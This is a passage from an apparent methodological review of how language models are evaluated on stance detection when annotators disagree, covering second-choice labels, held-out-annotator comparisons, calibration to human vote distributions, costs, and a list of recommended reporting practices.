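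A single annotator can also express doubt. For SCRum-9, the dataset of replies to rumours, Li and colleagues asked annotators to rate their confidence in each label from 1 to 5. Anyone who gave a rating below 3 had to name a second choice or mark the reply as highly uncertain. The annotators gave a second label in 26 percent of their 18,280 annotations. In most of these cases they hesitated between *comment* and either *confirming* or *rejecting*, which are also the labels on which annotators disagree with each other.

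Agreement rose when Li and colleagues counted annotators' second choices and confidence as well as their first choices. They represented each person's answers as a vector and compared the vectors' directions. Agreement was 0.49 for first choices alone and 0.60 with the other answers included. Many annotators who disagreed had therefore considered the other person's label.

In the benchmark, Li and colleagues first scored models against the majority first choice, then also counted a prediction as correct if it matched the second choice. Scores rose substantially for every model and language. Mistral's score on Polish, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.50 on a measure that gives most weight to *confirming* and *rejecting*. They conclude that in ambiguous cases the models' answers are often plausible alternative readings rather than plain errors.

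However, accepting two answers would raise any model's score. On a reply with two accepted answers, guessing at random among the four labels would be right 50 percent of the time instead of 25. A fair test would compare each model's gain with the gain from guessing.

A model can also match annotators' second choices because it favours some labels overall. DeepSeek, tested without examples, tended to answer *comment* when annotators hesitated between a side and *comment*, but it overused that label on the whole dataset. A smaller model, trained on replies DeepSeek wrote, had the opposite tendency and chose a side more often. Both could match many second choices this way without detecting which replies were doubtful.

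### Comparison with a held-out human

Another approach is to test whether a model could replace one of the annotators. Goyal and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and the four graduate students who had labelled 40 statements from group discussions. For each statement, they set aside one student's label, averaged the other three (with *oppose* coded as 0, *neutral* as 1 and *support* as 2), and checked whether the model's label or the held-out student's label was closer to that average. Repeating this for every student gave 160 comparisons.

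GPT-4o was closer in 36 comparisons and the held-out student in 10, with 114 ties. GPT-4o therefore matched or beat the student in 150 of the 160 comparisons (94 percent), and the student matched or beat GPT-4o in 124 (78 percent).

Matching a consensus is easier than it seems from these numbers. Suppose three students choose *support*, one chooses *neutral*, and the model chooses *support*. The model ties with the three supporters and beats the fourth student, so it matches or beats all four by giving the most common answer. Whenever a student dissents, for good or bad reasons, the model can beat that student in the same way.

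Averaging also rewards a model for answering *neutral* on divided statements. If two students choose *support* and two choose *oppose*, the average of any three is either 0.67 or 1.33. A model that answers *neutral* (1) is closer to that average than the held-out student, whichever student is held out. A program that always answered *neutral* would be a useful baseline, but Goyal and colleagues do not report one.

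The result still suggests that GPT-4o estimated the group's view at least as well as a typical student did. The 160 comparisons are not independent, but the model also leads when each statement counts once. It was closer on 21 statements, the students were closer on 4, and 15 were ties. Estimating the group's view suited the study, which aimed to average labels over thousands of statements. The result doesn't establish that the model's labels matched what the speakers thought, or that the model could predict which statements would divide the students, since it gave only one label for each statement.

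The held-out design is fairer than the common practice of comparing a model's agreement with the majority label to one human's agreement with another. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns against this comparison. The majority label is steadier than one person's label, which gives the model an advantage. The paper proposes "rater equivalence", the number of independent human raters needed to match a model's performance. A model equivalent to one rater could replace a single annotator, and one equivalent to five would be more useful than most of the panels that label stance datasets.

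### Separate scores for clear and conflicting texts

Models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Suppose 80 percent of a benchmark's texts are clear and 20 percent are ambiguous. One model is right on 90 percent of the clear texts and matches the gold label on 50 percent of the ambiguous ones. Another scores 85 and 70 percent. Both have an accuracy of 82 percent, but the first is better at reading clear texts, and the second is better at predicting the majority label when annotators disagree.

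Zhang attributes much disagreement to the way annotators combine the parts of an attitude, and recommends reporting scores separately for conflicting texts, in which the writer supports one part of the target and opposes another. A rising F1 on those texts could mean that models have learnt to weigh the parts as most annotators do. Zhang has not yet scored any models this way.

Sorting texts by how annotators voted is simpler, but it requires enough annotators per text. A tweet that 70 percent of people would label *favor* gets a unanimous vote from three annotators 37 percent of the time, so a group of tweets classed as clear because three annotators agreed would contain many ambiguous ones. With eight annotators, the vote is unanimous 6 percent of the time. Researchers should sort the texts before testing any models, because sorting them by how difficult they are for a model would mix ambiguity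 with the model's weaknesses.

A further step is to score each part of the target separately. For the tweet that accepts climate change but says a carbon tax will destroy the economy, a model would be right to answer *favor* on the science and *against* on the policy, and would not have to guess which part the annotators considered more important. Zhang suggests keeping the ordinary label alongside the separate ones, so that new results remain comparable with old ones.

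This kind of test has to count "not applicable" as an answer. Otherwise a model could label every tweet as expressing a view on policy without being penalised on the tweets that never mention policy. The choice of parts also matters, because a vaguely defined part could bring back the ambiguity that the separate labels are meant to remove. Zhang's annotators agreed most about concrete subjects with recognisable vocabulary, such as Joe Biden's health, and least about broad ones, such as criticism of government over school closures.

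### Whether a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement

A model would be more useful if its confidence were lower on the texts that people disagree about. The most direct evidence on whether reasoning or training achieves this comes from tasks other than stance detection, so it is only a guide to what might work.

Ni and colleagues compared ordinary language models with versions of DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. On items that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the ordinary models in only 18 percent of 50 comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step brought them closer to the human split in 70 percent of the comparisons on the same kind of item.

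Ni and colleagues then read 40 cases in which the reasoning models and ordinary models differed. The reasoning models usually focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. Training on mathematics and code, where one answer is right, may have encouraged this. The ordinary models more often took into account how people with different backgrounds might react. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

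Training on annotators' votes has had clearer effects. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that classifiers should be trained this way because they already produce a probability for each label, which makes a single gold label the wrong target when annotators systematically disagree. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how far its predictions were from the human votes on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

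| Training | Distance from human votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| full distributions | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| full distributions, extra weight on divided items | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its predictions further from the human votes. Accuracy can therefore rise while overconfidence worsens. Training on the full distributions of votes improved both measures. The benefit was much smaller on a set of emotional speech recordings, where the distance from the human votes was 0.580 after training on majority labels and 0.544 with the full method.

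Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to give one label, an explanation and a confidence score. On a sarcasm dataset, a Qwen model trained only on majority labels had an average gap of 0.216 between its implied probabilities and the annotators' votes. Adding explanations and confidence scores to the training examples reduced the gap to 0.158, and the full method to 0.146. Accuracy rose from 84.4 to 85.6 percent. Each text had only four to six annotators, so some of the remaining gap is probably chance variation in their votes.

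This skill carried over only partly to new tasks. A model trained on sentiment and tested on sarcasm had a gap of 0.301, compared with 0.423 for an untrained model. Stance detection would therefore probably need its own data with many votes per text.

### Cost, careless answers and single labels

Collecting many answers per text is expensive. SCRum-9 took more than 405 hours of annotation and cost about $8,150, or 45 cents per annotation. At that rate, 100 annotations for each of its 7,516 replies would cost about $335,000. But a benchmark doesn't need large panels for every text. Thirty annotators for each of 300 texts would cost about $4,000 and be enough for a useful test of whether models recognise disagreement. The individual answers for SemEval-2016 and SCRum-9 are also already public.

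A second objection is that soft labels may preserve careless errors. If one of eight annotators clicks the wrong button, the soft label shifts by 12.5 percentage points. To reduce this problem, Ni and colleagues built their set of divided items from texts where at least two annotators had rejected the majority label. Small models trained on human votes could also predict the splits on new texts fairly well, which would be impossible if the disagreement came only from random mistakes.

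Predictable disagreement can still come from mistakes. The American workers who misread #repealthe8th in the SemEval abortion tweets all lacked the same knowledge, and a model could learn to reproduce their mistake. Check questions can remove careless workers, but only someone who knows the subject can find errors of this kind. Researchers should correct these errors before they compute soft labels, and keep the dissenting votes that a careful reader could defend.

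Many users need one answer, for example to decide which posts a moderator should see. They can take the most probable label and use the confidence score to send doubtful cases to a person. Lu and colleagues' proposed method produces output in this form.

Single labels do more harm when the goal is to count opinions. Suppose 1,000 tweets each split readers 60 to 40 between *favor* and *against*. Counting majority labels gives 1,000 supporters and no opponents, while adding up the soft labels gives 600 and 400. The second count is more cautious, but it doesn't estimate what the authors believe, because 60 percent of readers choosing *favor* doesn't mean that 60 percent of such tweets come from supporters. Opinion researchers would do better to report how much the result changes when the doubtful tweets are counted differently, and to check a sample of tweets against their authors' self-reported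 views.

### What a stance evaluation should report

- The number of annotators per text, their instructions, and their individual answers.
- Accuracy or F1 for each label, next to the score of a program that always gives the most common label.
- Cross-entropy against the annotators' votes, and how the researchers obtained the model's probabilities.
- Separate scores for texts on which annotators agreed and texts that divided them, with the number of texts in each group.
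- Wins, ties and losses against held-out annotators, with the same figures for a program that always answers *neutral*.
- Scores for each part of a target that combines several issues, with "not applicable" as a possible answer.
- How often the model changes its answer correctly when researchers swap or negate the target.
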